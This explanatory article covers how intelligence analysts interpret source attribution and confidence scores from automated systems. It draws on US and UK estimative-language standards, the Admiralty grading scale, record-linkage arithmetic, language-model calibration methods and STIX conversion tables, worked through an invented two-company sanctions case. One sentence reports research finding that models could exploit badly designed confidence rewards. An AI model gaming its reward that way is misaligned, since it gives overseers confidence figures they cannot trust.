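# Source attribution and confidence scores in automated outputs for intelligence analysts

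## Sources, likelihood and confidence in intelligence reports

Intelligence analysts work out what is probably happening from reports, records, images and intercepted messages, many of them incomplete and some meant to deceive. Software now does part of this work by searching document collections, picking out objects in photographs, drafting summaries, and proposing that two records concern the same person, organisation or event (an automated link). These systems often list the documents or data their output is based on (source attribution) and give a number or grade for how certain it is (a confidence score). An analyst who repeats the output in a report is responsible for it, and so needs to understand it and be able to check it.

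Intelligence services had conventions for writing about sources and doubt long before such software existed. An automated link has to fit those conventions before it can support a judgment in a report, and in several places it doesn't fit easily.

### Two companies and a number

In an invented case, an analyst is tracing who buys machine tools for a foreign missile programme. One buyer, Tarvik Trading, is already on a sanctions list. Another company, Osmere Freight, has started ordering the same tools. The analyst's software shows the two as the same firm, with "98%" beside the link, and cites records that match on director, telephone number and address.

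The analyst still needs to know a good deal, even though the case looks strong. Some agents who set up companies give hundreds of clients the same director, office address and switchboard. If Tarvik and Osmere both used such an agent, the three matches show only that they shared one. The matches may also come from a single old filing that several databases copied. The display may leave out evidence against a match, such as two different registration numbers. "The same firm" could also mean either one legal entity trading under two names or two entities with one owner, and a sanctions lawyer would treat those differently.

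Then there is the 98% itself. It might mean that 98 in every 100 links with that score have proved correct, or it might only measure how closely the fields resemble each other, depending on how the system calculates it. An analyst in a hurry could also take it for any of these judgments, which intelligence services try to keep apart:

- Likelihood is how probable it is that an event or state of affairs is real, here that Tarvik and Osmere are one firm.
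- Analytic confidence is an analyst's rating of how sound the evidence and reasoning behind a judgment are.
- Source reliability is how far a source can be trusted, judged apart from the particular thing it reports. A company registry that checks nothing it receives is a poor source, even on the days when the address it holds is correct.

### Putting likelihood into words

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets out the main US rules in *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203). The Federation of American Scientists still gives the January 2015 text in its list of directives, and the later amendments mostly concern training and complaints. Analysts who express a likelihood must use one of two parallel sets of seven terms, which correspond to seven ranges of probability.

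Britain has a similar scale, the Probability Yardstick, from the office of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), which sets standards for British analysts. The current version is in PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

| US terms (either set) | US range | UK term | UK range (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost no chance / remote | 1–5% | remote chance | above 0 to 5% |
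| very unlikely / highly improbable | 5–20% | highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| unlikely / improbable | 20–45% | unlikely | 25–35% |
| roughly even chance / roughly even odds | 45–55% | realistic possibility | 40% to below 50% |
| likely / probable | 55–80% | likely or probable | 55–75% |
| very likely / highly probable | 80–95% | highly likely | 80–90% |
| almost certain / nearly certain | 95–99% | almost certain | 95% to below 100% |

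The American and British scales are similar but not interchangeable. A 40% chance is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one. The American ranges share end points, so 20% falls under two terms, while the British ranges have gaps between them. ODNI strongly encourages analysts to use only one set of terms, and a product that mixes sets must include a note that the terms mean the same thing. Experiments can test whether readers interpret the terms as the scales define them.

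PHIA explains that it uses words because most intelligence judgments do not come from quantitative data, so a figure such as 55% would look more precise than it is. The Yardstick also stops analysts from using "might" to hint at a judgment without making one. With an automated link, the figure comes first and somebody has to put it into words. On either scale 98% falls in the top band, so the obvious sentence is "Tarvik and Osmere are almost certainly the same firm". That sentence is justified only if the 98% is the probability that they are the same firm, and if nothing else the analyst knows should raise or lower it. A resemblance score is not such a probability, so it does not belong on either scale, however high it is.

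### Analytic confidence

Likelihood and analytic confidence are easy to confuse because ordinary English uses "confident" for both. An analyst might give a 50% chance to heads on a fair coin toss, and also to either fighter in a boxing match between two people the analyst has never heard of. Confidence in the coin estimate is much higher because that estimate will not change, whereas the boxing estimate could change substantially once the analyst checks the fighters' records.

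Under ICD 203, analytic confidence may rest on the logic and evidence behind a judgment, including the quantity and quality of the source material, and on how well the analyst understands the topic. ODNI also wants analysts to name the causes of their uncertainty, such as old information or gaps in knowledge, and where appropriate to say what new evidence would change their judgment. A product that states a confidence level must not put it in the same sentence as a degree of likelihood. "We have high confidence that Tarvik and Osmere are probably the same firm" breaks this rule. An analyst would have to write that the two are probably the same firm and give the confidence level in a separate sentence, such as "Our confidence in this judgment is moderate because the matching records may have a common origin."

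The rule grew out of complaints, according to a 2019 paper from the US National Intelligence University (NIU) that the government released in 2024. The 2007 version of ICD 203 required analysts to state a level of confidence but didn't define the levels, so agencies defined them differently. All of them put the quality of sources first, and some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. Senior readers found the resulting sentences confusing, and in 2013 Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director of national intelligence, told analysts working on the most senior products to state probability and confidence separately. The 2015 directive made this a general requirement.

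Earlier attempts had not lasted. Marchio, in *If the Weatherman Can*, describes how Samuel Wilson, the general who ran the Defense Intelligence Agency in the 1970s, wondered why analysts could not give percentages as weather forecasters did. In a 1976 pilot, the agency's analysts gave a percentage for the chance that a judgment was valid and a letter for their confidence in the source material. The agency dropped the pilot, but ICD 203 now requires roughly the same separation.

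NIU calls likelihood and confidence distinct but related, and illustrates the point with two imaginary countries. "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow", with moderate confidence, makes sense. "Almost certainly", with low confidence, is nonsense in NIU's view, because an analyst with weak evidence should not be almost certain. Poor sources should move the likelihood towards the middle as well as lower the confidence. The paper also reports that the 2015 rule did not end the confusion, and that "moderate" seems to have become the default for most products. Stating likelihood and confidence in separate sentences prevents one kind of misreading, but it does not tell an analyst how to choose the confidence level.

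Tarvik and Osmere take the Sylvania example to mean that a finished report cannot comfortably combine "98%" with "low confidence". If the analyst suspects a company agent, the likelihood has to come down too. A screen that reads "98% confidence" makes this harder to see, because in software "confidence" usually means the chance that the output is right, which an intelligence report would call likelihood. ICD 203 governs the analyst's product and not the screen, so the analyst has to separate likelihood from confidence before writing.

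### The British rating and the Butler Review

The British approach to confidence goes back indirectly to the Iraq war. In July 2004 a committee under Lord Butler reported on the intelligence about Iraq's weapons. Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, a study for Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and the signals agency GCHQ, summarise the Butler report's main complaint: several key judgments by the Joint Intelligence Committee, which issues Britain's central assessments, had not properly reflected the limits of the underlying intelligence.

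Butler's committee asked the Joint Intelligence Committee to state significant limitations next to its key judgments. It also asked the intelligence community to review its conventions, but did not design a scale or argue for any particular wording. The UK government's official reply, *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2005), announced that each assessment would include a box setting out the extent and depth of the information behind it, and that different kinds of intelligence report would use common terms to describe sources. The government also created a Professional Head of Intelligence Analysis to advise on methods and training. That post is the forerunner of today's PHIA, which publishes the Yardstick and its companion, the Analytical Confidence Rating.

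Analysts rate confidence as High, Moderate or Low, using an evaluation tool that covers the information base, the rigour of the analysis, and the complexity and volatility of the subject. PHIA describes confidence as the "soundness and stability" of the foundations under a likelihood. Stability is useful to readers because it indicates how easily the judgment could change. Analysts accompany the rating with a short statement of what uncertainty remains and, where appropriate, what would reduce it.

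An analyst could apply the same test to the two companies without any software. The information base is three matches of unknown origin. Rigour depends on whether anyone has considered the company agent. On volatility, firms that evade sanctions often change names and directors, so a link that was right last year may be wrong now. Confidence would probably be Low or Moderate, with a statement that bank or ownership records would raise it. None of this can be inferred from the 98% figure, which would be the same whether or not anyone had considered these points.

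### Grading the source and the information

An older system, called the Admiralty scale or the NATO system, grades raw reports before anyone draws conclusions from them. It gives each report a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the credibility of its information. The definitions below come from Dragos's *STANAG 2511*, which reproduces a NATO agreement of January 2003.

| Source reliability | Information credibility |
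|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability cannot be judged | 6: truth cannot be judged |

Analysts must decide the letter and the number independently, because a good source can pass on a bad report and vice versa. A report that is probably true, from a source that is usually reliable, gets B2. If the same source sends a report that nobody can compare with anything known, it gets B6.

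F and 6 are not the lowest ratings on their scales, even though they come last. In the 2003 definitions, F means that nobody has used the source before, while E means that the source has proved unworthy of any confidence. A program that converted the letters to scores from one to six would therefore rank an untested source below a discredited one.

The numbers are less consistent than the letters because they use two different criteria. To earn a 1, new information must certainly come from a different source than the information already on file. If its independence is in doubt, but the quantity and quality of earlier reports make it likely to be true, the grade is 2. Grades 3 to 5 depend instead on how well the report agrees with the target's past behaviour. A true report of a sudden change in behaviour could therefore earn a 4 or a 5, which is unfortunate because such reports are often the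 ones that matter most.

The requirement of independence applies to Tarvik and Osmere. The three matching fields do not confirm one another if they all come from one filing, even though they appear to. In that case, the analyst could not honestly give the information a 1. To find out, the analyst would have to check the origin of each record.

*Admiralty Scale*, a small set of machine-readable tags, lets software store these grades alongside a report and display them. The system in the example could therefore show the grade of each record it relied on. It would still need a sensible way to combine the grades, which the NATO definitions don't provide because they cover one report at a time.

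### What a citation has to do

Grades help little if the reader cannot find the source. ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, also from January 2015 and known as ICD 206, covers citations in American intelligence reports, which should let readers retrieve the sources and judge their quality and scope.

The basic unit is the source reference citation, a numbered endnote. An analyst adds one whenever the text quotes a source directly, or whenever a judgment, an estimate or even a confidence level depends on a source. The endnote identifies who produced the information and gives its title, its date, the page where there is one, security markings, and an identifier precise enough to lead to that source and no other. Some of the other requirements read almost as if someone had written them for automated links:

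- The citation should point to the most original source that has the information in a usable form. For a shared address that would usually mean the registry filing, not a commercial database that copied it.
- The relevance of the source should be obvious to a reader who looks it up. If it makes sense only together with another source, the text has to explain why. Osmere's telephone number means nothing until the reader also sees Tarvik's.
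- Background reading goes in a separate, optional list. A reader can then tell which sources the analysis depends on.
- If a source may change or disappear, as a web page may, the agency must keep a record of it for at least a year.

A source descriptor adds a brief account of a single source's strengths and weaknesses. ODNI mentions accuracy, completeness and age, the possibility of deception, and the source's access, motives, bias and expertise. For the registry, a useful descriptor might be that it accepts directors' names without checking their identities and that the entry is six years old. The descriptor has to appear in either the main text or the endnote.

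The source summary statement should describe the strengths and weaknesses of the source base as a whole, identify the sources that matter most to the key judgments, and note where sources conflict or meaningfully corroborate one another. ODNI strongly encourages this statement but does not require it, and considers it more important as a product grows more complex or cites more sources. It may be the most valuable of the three for automated links, because a list of matching records does not show whether they are independent, and somebody has to work that out and write it down.

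ICD 206 counts a data record or a database as a source, so the records behind the link qualify. It is less clear whether the software that joined them does, a question that rules on citing AI address. Either way, ICD 203 requires products to identify the methodologies behind a judgment as well as the sources, so an analyst who relied on the link but mentioned only the registry would omit part of the method.

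### Three meanings of transparency

People who ask for a transparent system may want different things, and a display can provide one of them without the others.

They may want to know where a claim came from, which requires source attribution and provenance, the recorded history of a piece of information from its origin through every processing step. For the two companies, provenance would include the original filings, their collection dates, and any copying or merging before the information reached the analyst's screen. In its Common Analytical Standards, Britain's PHIA (2025) similarly expects analysts to keep a fully referenced version of each product for audit, with notes on the main evidence for each judgment and on contradictory information that affects it.

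Analysts may want to know how likely the claim is to be right. The 98% score answers this only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 98 of every 100 links with this score are correct. Establishing that requires checking how many past links with this score were correct, preferably for similar companies. Citations cannot establish it, however many there are.

Or they may want to know how the system reached its output, including which fields it compared, how much weight it gave to a shared director, and whether a different registration number would have broken the link. Hughes and colleagues warn that an output may combine sources of varying reliability, and that one model's output may become another's input, with errors building up. They also argue that a language model used by analysts must cite its sources accurately so that people can verify the information. Accurate citations help with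 that, but they don't show how the system reached its output. The system could cite three genuine records for Tarvik and Osmere but have linked the companies mainly because both trade in machine tools, and an analyst who opened all three records would find nothing wrong with them.

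## How a system computes a confidence score

The 98% score beside Tarvik and Osmere could come from a statistical model that weighs matching fields, a neural network trained on examples, or a language model that processed the records and generated a number. An analyst usually can't tell from the screen which method produced the score. This matters because the methods rest on different assumptions and go wrong for different reasons.

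### Weighing matching records

Record linkage, also called entity resolution, means deciding which records refer to the same person or thing without a shared identity number to match them by. Binette and Steorts (2020), in *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution*, trace the first computer method to 1959, when Howard Newcombe's team linked 34,138 birth records from British Columbia to 114,471 marriage records. The program found about 98.3% of the true matches, and about 0.7% of its links were wrong. Ten years later, Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter turned the idea into a formal theory, which remains the most widely used approach.

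For each field, their method needs the probability m that the field agrees when both records describe the same firm, and the probability u that it agrees when they describe different firms. According to Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to linkage software from Britain's Ministry of Justice, m is largely a measure of data quality and u a measure of coincidence. Misspellings and outdated entries lower m, while common names raise u. Dividing m by u gives the factor by which an agreement should raise the odds that the records describe the same firm.

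The calculation starts from prior odds, the odds that two entries refer to the same firm before the system compares their fields. Two entries picked from a large register almost never refer to the same firm, so this example uses prior odds of 1 to 100,000. That figure and the others in the example are invented.

| Evidence | m | u | Factor | Match weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior odds | | | 1/100,000 | −16.6 |
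| Same director | 0.95 | 0.01 | 95 | +6.6 |
| Same telephone number | 0.8 | 0.001 | 800 | +9.6 |
| Same address | 0.7 | 0.01 | 70 | +6.1 |
| Result | | | 53.2 | +5.7 |

Multiplying the factors gives odds of 53.2 to 1, or a probability of about 98% (53.2/54.2). The last column gives the factors as base-2 logarithms, which can be added instead of multiplied. Splink can chart these weights with one bar per field, which would show an analyst that most of the total weight came from the telephone number.

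If the address belongs to an agent who registers thousands of firms, and about seven in ten firms in the file are the agent's clients, two unrelated firms share the address about half the time. The address factor falls from 70 to 0.7/0.5, or 1.4, and the result falls from 98% to about 52%, although the same three fields match. Software makes this adjustment only if it treats common values differently from rare ones. Fellegi and Sunter allowed for this, and Binette and Steorts give the example that two records sharing the first name "Xander" are more likely to match than two sharing "John".

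A field that the software ignores can change the score just as much. If one legal entity appears under two different registration numbers only 1% of the time, through typing errors, a mismatch in that field has a factor of about 0.01 and lowers the original 98% to 35%. The score also depends on the prior. The three matches give 35% with prior odds of 1 to 10 million, and 99.98% with prior odds of 1 to 1,000. An analyst who sees only the final percentage can't tell which prior the software used.

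Multiplying the factors also assumes that the fields are independent, meaning that among unrelated firms, a shared director does not make a shared telephone number more likely. Company agents break this assumption because an agent can give every client the same director, telephone number and address. If one unrelated pair in a thousand shares such an agent, every u in the table could still be correct for its own field, but the three agreements would be a single coincidence with a probability of 0.001. The correct factor for all three together would be about 532 (0.95 × 0.8 × 0.7, divided by 0.001) rather than 5.3 million, and the probability that the firms are the same would be about 0.5%.

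Real data seldom meet the assumption fully. Binette and Steorts cite work from 2019 in which relying on it did little harm when the fields separated matches from non-matches well, but models that allowed for dependence were more accurate when the fields were weak. They also describe how programs often estimate m and u without any checked examples. An algorithm called expectation-maximisation starts with guesses, calculates how likely each pair is to be a match, re-estimates m and u from those probabilities, and repeats until the estimates barely change. A program can therefore give a link a precise percentage even if nobody has checked any of the program's links against the truth.

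Fellegi and Sunter used two thresholds. Pairs above the upper one are links, pairs below the lower one are non-links, and people review the possible links in between. Some systems have only one threshold. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Splink Master Record*, software that compares prison, probation and court records treats any pair above a set probability as the same person and gives that person a new linked identifier. Unless the system includes the probability with the identifier, the next user of the record will not see that the match is uncertain.

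### Scores from image classifiers

A neural network that sorts images into classes computes its confidence scores from raw numbers called logits, one for each class. The softmax function raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results, so the scores are positive and add up to 1. If a satellite image gets logits of 4 for "missile launcher", 2 for "crane" and 1 for "lorry", the scores are 84%, 11% and 4%.

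Softmax makes these scores add up to 100%, as probabilities do, but it does not guarantee that they match how often the system is right. Training raises the score of the correct label, and in a large network the scores on the training images can keep rising after the network has stopped getting better at new ones, which leaves it overconfident. The network also cannot answer "none of these" unless its designers include such a class, so it would divide 100% among launcher, crane and lorry even for a photograph of a grain silo. Blasch, Sung and colleagues (2019), some of them staff of US defence and security agencies, complain in *Artificial Intelligence Strategies for National Security and Safety Standards* that many machine-learning techniques look for a boundary between classes and do not quantify uncertainty.

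### Scores from language models

Language models can give a confidence score for almost anything, including whether the names Tarvik and Osmere refer to the same company. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) groups 27 methods for producing these scores into three families: using token probabilities, measuring agreement among repeated answers to the same question, and asking the model how confident it is.

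A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens and computes a probability for every possible next token. When the answer is a single token, such as "Yes", its probability can serve as the confidence score. Longer answers are harder to score because the same meaning can be phrased in many ways. "They are the same firm" and "Osmere is Tarvik under another name" divide the probability between them, so each may score low even if the model almost always gives one or the other. Developers have tried multiplying the token probabilities or averaging them over the length of the answer, but neither method combines the probabilities of different phrasings. These methods also need token probabilities, which most commercial models don't reveal, as *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) points out.

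A system can ask any model how confident it is in its answer. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) uses a typical prompt, which repeats the question and the model's answer and requests a number from 0 (completely unsure) to 100 (absolutely certain). In a variant called P(True), the system asks the model whether its answer is true or false and uses the probability of the token for "true" as the score. Spelling can affect this score, so *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) adds up the probabilities of several forms of "True" and several forms of "False" before comparing the totals.

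A confidence score that the model writes out also depends on the wording of the request. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, kept the answers to 100 trivia questions fixed and asked for confidence again with equivalent prompts. The scores moved by 0.043 to 0.084 on average. With a cut-off at 0.8, between 4% and 9% of decisions to accept or reject an answer changed. The study is small, but for an analyst who uses a fixed acceptance threshold, rewording a prompt can move a link's score across it.

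The system can measure agreement by asking the model the same question many times and counting how often the answers match. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) had a second model reduce each answer to its meaning, grouped the answers that meant the same thing, and used the largest group's share as the score. If 49 of 50 answers mean "same firm", the score is 98%. Grouping by meaning keeps differences in phrasing from lowering the score, but the method requires 50 runs.

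Nakkiran and colleagues found that such scores were often well calibrated for base models, which have learned only to predict text. Their explanation is that a model with 70% agreement on questions where it is right 60% of the time could predict its training text better by making those answers less likely, and that training usually makes such easy improvements. This requires the model to have, in effect, an estimate of its answer before it starts writing. Step-by-step reasoning interferes because the answer may not be settled until the reasoning is finished. Calibration was unreliable when models reasoned this way, and also in models further trained to follow instructions, which analysts are more likely to encounter than base models.

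Agreement shows how stable an answer is, but a stable answer can be wrong. In the trivia study by Meyer and colleagues, every repeated answer supported the mistake in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. If all 50 runs about Tarvik and Osmere use the same false filing, they may well agree on a wrong answer too. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that whether token scores or stated scores perform better can depend on the measure used to compare them, even when the answers are identical.

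### Calibration, Brier score and expected calibration error

Two common measures test calibration, the match between confidence scores and results, on outputs already known to be correct or wrong. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups outputs with similar scores, finds the gap between the average score and the proportion correct in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each output's score and its result (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). Lower values are better for both measures.

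Suppose an agency has checked ten links. The software gave five of them a score of 0.9, and four of those were correct. It gave the other five a score of 0.6, and two of those were correct. The gaps between score and accuracy are 0.1 and 0.2, which average to an ECE of 0.15. For the Brier score, each correct link at 0.9 adds 0.01 and the wrong one adds 0.81, while each correct link at 0.6 adds 0.16 and each wrong one adds 0.36. The total is 2.25, so the Brier score is 0.225 per link. The table compares these scores with two alternatives for the same ten links.

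| Scores given to the ten links | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for five, 0.6 for five | 0.15 | 0.225 |
| 0.6 for all ten | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 for five, 0.4 for five | 0 | 0.20 |

Giving every link a score of 0.6 produces a perfect ECE because six of the ten are correct, but it doesn't help an analyst decide which links to check. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, warns that a constant score can be calibrated and still carry no information about individual cases. The Brier score is a partial safeguard because it also rewards separating correct links from incorrect ones. The survey adds that ECE depends on the number and boundaries of the groups, and that changing them can change which method ranks first.

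Verifying a high score takes many past cases. If a 98% score is accurate, an agency should expect one error among 50 past links with that score. But a system that is right only 94% of the time would still show one error or none in about a fifth of such checks. Calibration also depends on the set of cases. Software that is calibrated over a whole company register may be badly miscalibrated for firms that evade sanctions, which are a tiny and unusual part of it.

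### Training a model to state its confidence

The extra training that makes language models useful tends to worsen their calibration. In tests of six models, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that instruction training raised accuracy by 3.7% on average and expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1%. One likely cause is the way developers reward models for solving problems. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, a model isn't penalized for guessing or rewarded for stating its confidence accurately.

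Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward. The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and receives:

reward = (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) − (q − result)²

The subtracted part is the Brier score for that one answer. At a stated confidence of 0.9, a correct answer receives a reward of 0.99 and a wrong answer receives −0.81. A wrong answer at 0.1 receives −0.01. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, where it is p². Since p² grows with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. This does not hold for every formula that rewards honest reporting of confidence. With a logarithmic penalty in place of the Brier score, an answer with an even chance of being right would receive about −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated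 confidence of zero would receive 0.

The experiment used a small model and 20,000 questions that require facts from several paragraphs. A third of the questions were missing one of the two necessary paragraphs, and another third were missing both. ECE was 0.37 with ordinary reward training and 0.03 with the new reward, while accuracy was almost the same, at 63.0% and 62.1% respectively. On six unfamiliar sets of questions, the new reward gave an ECE of 0.21, which was better than the 0.46 from ordinary training but still a large average gap between confidence and accuracy. An intelligence agency would mostly use such a model on unfamiliar material.

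Several 2026 papers develop the idea. *RL-ARC* (2026) has the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as its answer, and uses both during training. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) trains the model so that repeated answers agree more when they are correct, without using a stated confidence number. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) adds a preparatory stage of training, which reduced the ECE of agreement-based scores from 17.6 to 9.7 percentage points on familiar kinds of question and from 30.5 to 18.2 on unfamiliar ones. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), however, found that models could exploit badly designed confidence rewards, and that accuracy then fell most on harder questions.

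### Correcting scores afterwards

Developers can also adjust the scores without changing the model. Temperature scaling divides every logit by one number, the temperature, before applying softmax. With a temperature of 2, the logits in the satellite example become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the score for "missile launcher" drops from 84% to 63%. Developers choose the temperature that best fits a set of labelled images they kept out of training. The order of the classes never changes, so accuracy stays the same.

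Temperature scaling usually improves calibration on images like those used to choose the temperature, but it doesn't guarantee an improvement. Because it adjusts every score with the same number, it can't correct a model that is overconfident about launchers and underconfident about cranes. If the sensor or terrain changes, the chosen temperature may no longer calibrate the scores well.

Conformal prediction gives a set of answers instead of a better percentage. Suppose developers have 99 labelled images and want the set to include the correct class at least 90% of the time. For each image, they subtract the correct class's score from 1, which measures how badly the model did. They sort the 99 results and take the 90th smallest, say 0.89. For a new image, the system lists every class that scores at least 11% (1 minus 0.89). In the satellite example, the set is "missile launcher or crane".

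The guarantee holds even if the softmax scores are poor, because poor scores lead to larger sets. But it requires new cases to be exchangeable with the labelled ones, meaning that their order carries no information. Lin and colleagues add that exchangeability fails when a system works in steps and each step depends on earlier ones. The guarantee is also only an average, so nine sets in ten will contain the right class over many images, but sets for camouflaged launchers could miss it far more often if sets for other images miss it less often. The 90% is therefore not the probability that a particular object is a launcher or a crane.

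### Scores along a chain

Many outputs pass through several models. One might read a scanned filing, another pick out the director's name, a third link the companies and a fourth write the summary. If they are right 95%, 90%, 98% and 95% of the time, and every step has to be right, multiplying these rates gives about an 80% chance that the final output is correct. A summary that shows only the third model's 98% would leave out most of the risk of error.

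Multiplication again assumes independence. Lin and colleagues show what can go wrong with two steps that depend on the same coin toss. Each succeeds half the time, so a score of 50% is perfectly calibrated for each, and the product is 25%. If both succeed on heads, the true chance that both succeed is 50%. If one needs heads and the other tails, it is zero. For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation ρ between them, the chance that both succeed is:

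p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two steps are each right 90% of the time, the probability that both are right must be between 80% and 90%, whatever the correlation between them, so the product, 81%, can't be far off. The product can be further off for longer chains. Five such steps could all be right anywhere from 50% to 90% of the time, while multiplying gives 59%.

The steps often fail together. A smudged filing can cause errors in both reading the text and extracting names, and multiplying the steps' probabilities then makes the chain look less reliable than it is. When several models or records support the same conclusion, shared failures make their agreement weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time about whether two firms are the same, and the prior odds are even. If their errors are independent, their agreement gives odds of 81 to 1, or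 about 99%, that they are right, but if one has copied the other, the probability is still 90%.

Language models share mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 of them on multiple-choice questions and found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. If a display reports that three models from one company agree, their agreement may therefore be little better evidence than one model's answer.

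A later model in a chain may catch an earlier model's error, or may replace a correct answer with a wrong one. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) estimates the risk of error from what each model did with the message it received. The program learns how much a given exchange should raise or lower the receiver's risk if the sender was right, and how much if the sender was wrong, then weights the two by the sender's own estimated risk. Its AUROC, the chance that it assigns a higher risk to a randomly picked wrong output than to a randomly picked correct one, was on average about 0.05 higher than when the program looked only at the receiver's text. This gain is modest, comes from small models, and shows better ranking, not necessarily better calibration. The method also needs the full record of the exchange, so it doesn't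 work on a chain that kept only its final answer.

### Turning numbers into grades

Systems often have to exchange scores with other systems that use words or grades. STIX 2.1, a standard for sharing data on cyber threats, has fixed rules for this. In the text published by OASIS (2025), the standards body responsible for it, an optional confidence property holds a whole number from 0 to 100 for how confident the creator is that the data are correct. The standard does not say how to calculate the number, but anyone who presents it on one of five other scales must follow its conversion tables. The scores from the two-company example would come out like this:

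| Scale in STIX 2.1 | Score of 98 | Score of 52 |
|---|---|---|
| None / Low / Med / High | High | Med |
| 0–10 | 10 | 5 |
| Admiralty credibility | 1: confirmed by other sources | 3: possibly true |
| Words of estimative probability | highly likely / almost certain | even chance |
| DNI scale (ICD 203) | almost certain / nearly certain | roughly even chance |

The Admiralty row converts confidence scores into statements about evidence. Any score from 80 to 100 becomes "confirmed by other sources", whether or not another source exists. For Tarvik and Osmere, the software would in effect claim independent confirmation that the analyst has been unable to establish. A participant in a design discussion on an OASIS (2016) mailing list raised this problem, asking whether information that one tool marked "high" and another displayed as a 1 had actually been confirmed. The table went into the standard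 anyway. It does sensibly assign no number to a 6, the rating for information whose truth cannot be judged.

The DNI row uses the American terms but sets different boundaries for them. A score of 57 is "roughly even chance" in STIX but "likely" under ICD 203, and a score of 92 is "almost certain" in STIX but "very likely" under ICD 203. An analyst who copies the term from a STIX display into a report may therefore state a different likelihood from the one the score indicates.

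Converting grades back to numbers causes further trouble, because each grade becomes a single number. Both 71 and 98 become "High", and "High" becomes 85. If a program stores only the word, the next program will read 85 in both cases. The 98 then drops from "almost certain" to "very likely", and the 71 rises from "likely" to "very likely". On the Admiralty scale, the 71 goes from "probably true" to "confirmed by other sources" without any new information. Commercial products include conversions that could cause this error. EclecticIQ's *STIX 2.1 Common Properties* explains that the company's threat-intelligence platform converts incoming scores of 70–100 to "High".

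The conversion can also start from grades. CISA's *Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) Scoring Framework Used for Indicator Enrichment* (2021), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, sets out automatic checks on technical signs of an attack, such as a suspicious internet address. For an address that someone has reported as malicious, the rules run in this order:

- If it is on a list of known harmless addresses, the grade is Improbable and the score is 10.
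- If the organisation has seen it on its own networks, the grade is Confirmed and the score is 90.
- If an analyst has verified it before, the grade is Probably True and the score is 70.
- If another source confirms it, the grade is Possibly True and the score is 50. Otherwise it is Doubtfully True, with 30.

These numbers label the outcome of a check, and the method does not ensure that 90% of the addresses scored 90 are malicious. Confirmation by another source gets a score of only 50 here, which the STIX table grades as "possibly true", while the table's "confirmed by other sources" grade starts at 80. The rules deliberately ignore the submitter's reputation. This keeps source reliability separate from credibility, much as the Admiralty system intends, but readers then learn nothing about the source from the score.

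### Deception, poor sources and unfamiliar data

A score covers only the possibilities its designers put into the calculation. The Fellegi–Sunter example allows for two: the firms are the same, or they are different and match by chance. A third possibility is that someone copied Tarvik's details into Osmere's filing to mislead investigators. Suppose such a copy is a tenth as likely as a true match before anyone looks at the fields, and always reproduces all three. Including it lowers the probability that the firms are the same from 98% to 83%. To include it, the designers have to think of it and estimate how common it is, and they may have very little data for that estimate.

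Poor sources require a similar addition. An m estimated from the whole register averages careful and careless filings, so it doesn't reflect that a particular entry came from an office that checks nothing. Developers can estimate m and u separately for each source, or lower the weight of a poor one. They also need to record when one database has copied another, which depends on how the system tracks its sources. A language model can't allow for a false filing unless the prompt, its training or another document gives it reason to.

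Unfamiliar data can make every method in this section less reliable. The temperature, the conformal threshold and the estimates of u all come from past cases, and an opponent who learns how a system works has a reason to make the next case different. Blasch and colleagues recommend that AI products for intelligence come with standard information about their data, including possible denial and deception, and with documentation that helps users notice when they are applying a model to something its training data did not cover. Software can also test whether a new input resembles the training data and withhold the score if it does not, but that test is also based on examples, and the most inventive deception may not resemble any of them.

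## How a system attaches sources to an output

An analyst who doubts the 98% beside Tarvik and Osmere will probably check the list of records underneath it. Some systems build this list by logging every processing step as it happens. Others give a language model documents before it writes, search for documents after it has written, or remove documents to see whether the output changes. The resulting lists can look the same on a screen but provide different evidence of where the output came from.

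### What counts as a source

Wutschitz, Köpf and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective*, give a formal definition. A system f answers a query x for a group of users U from a dataset D. A source of the answer is any subset D′ of the data that yields the same output:

f(x, D′, U) = f(x, D, U)

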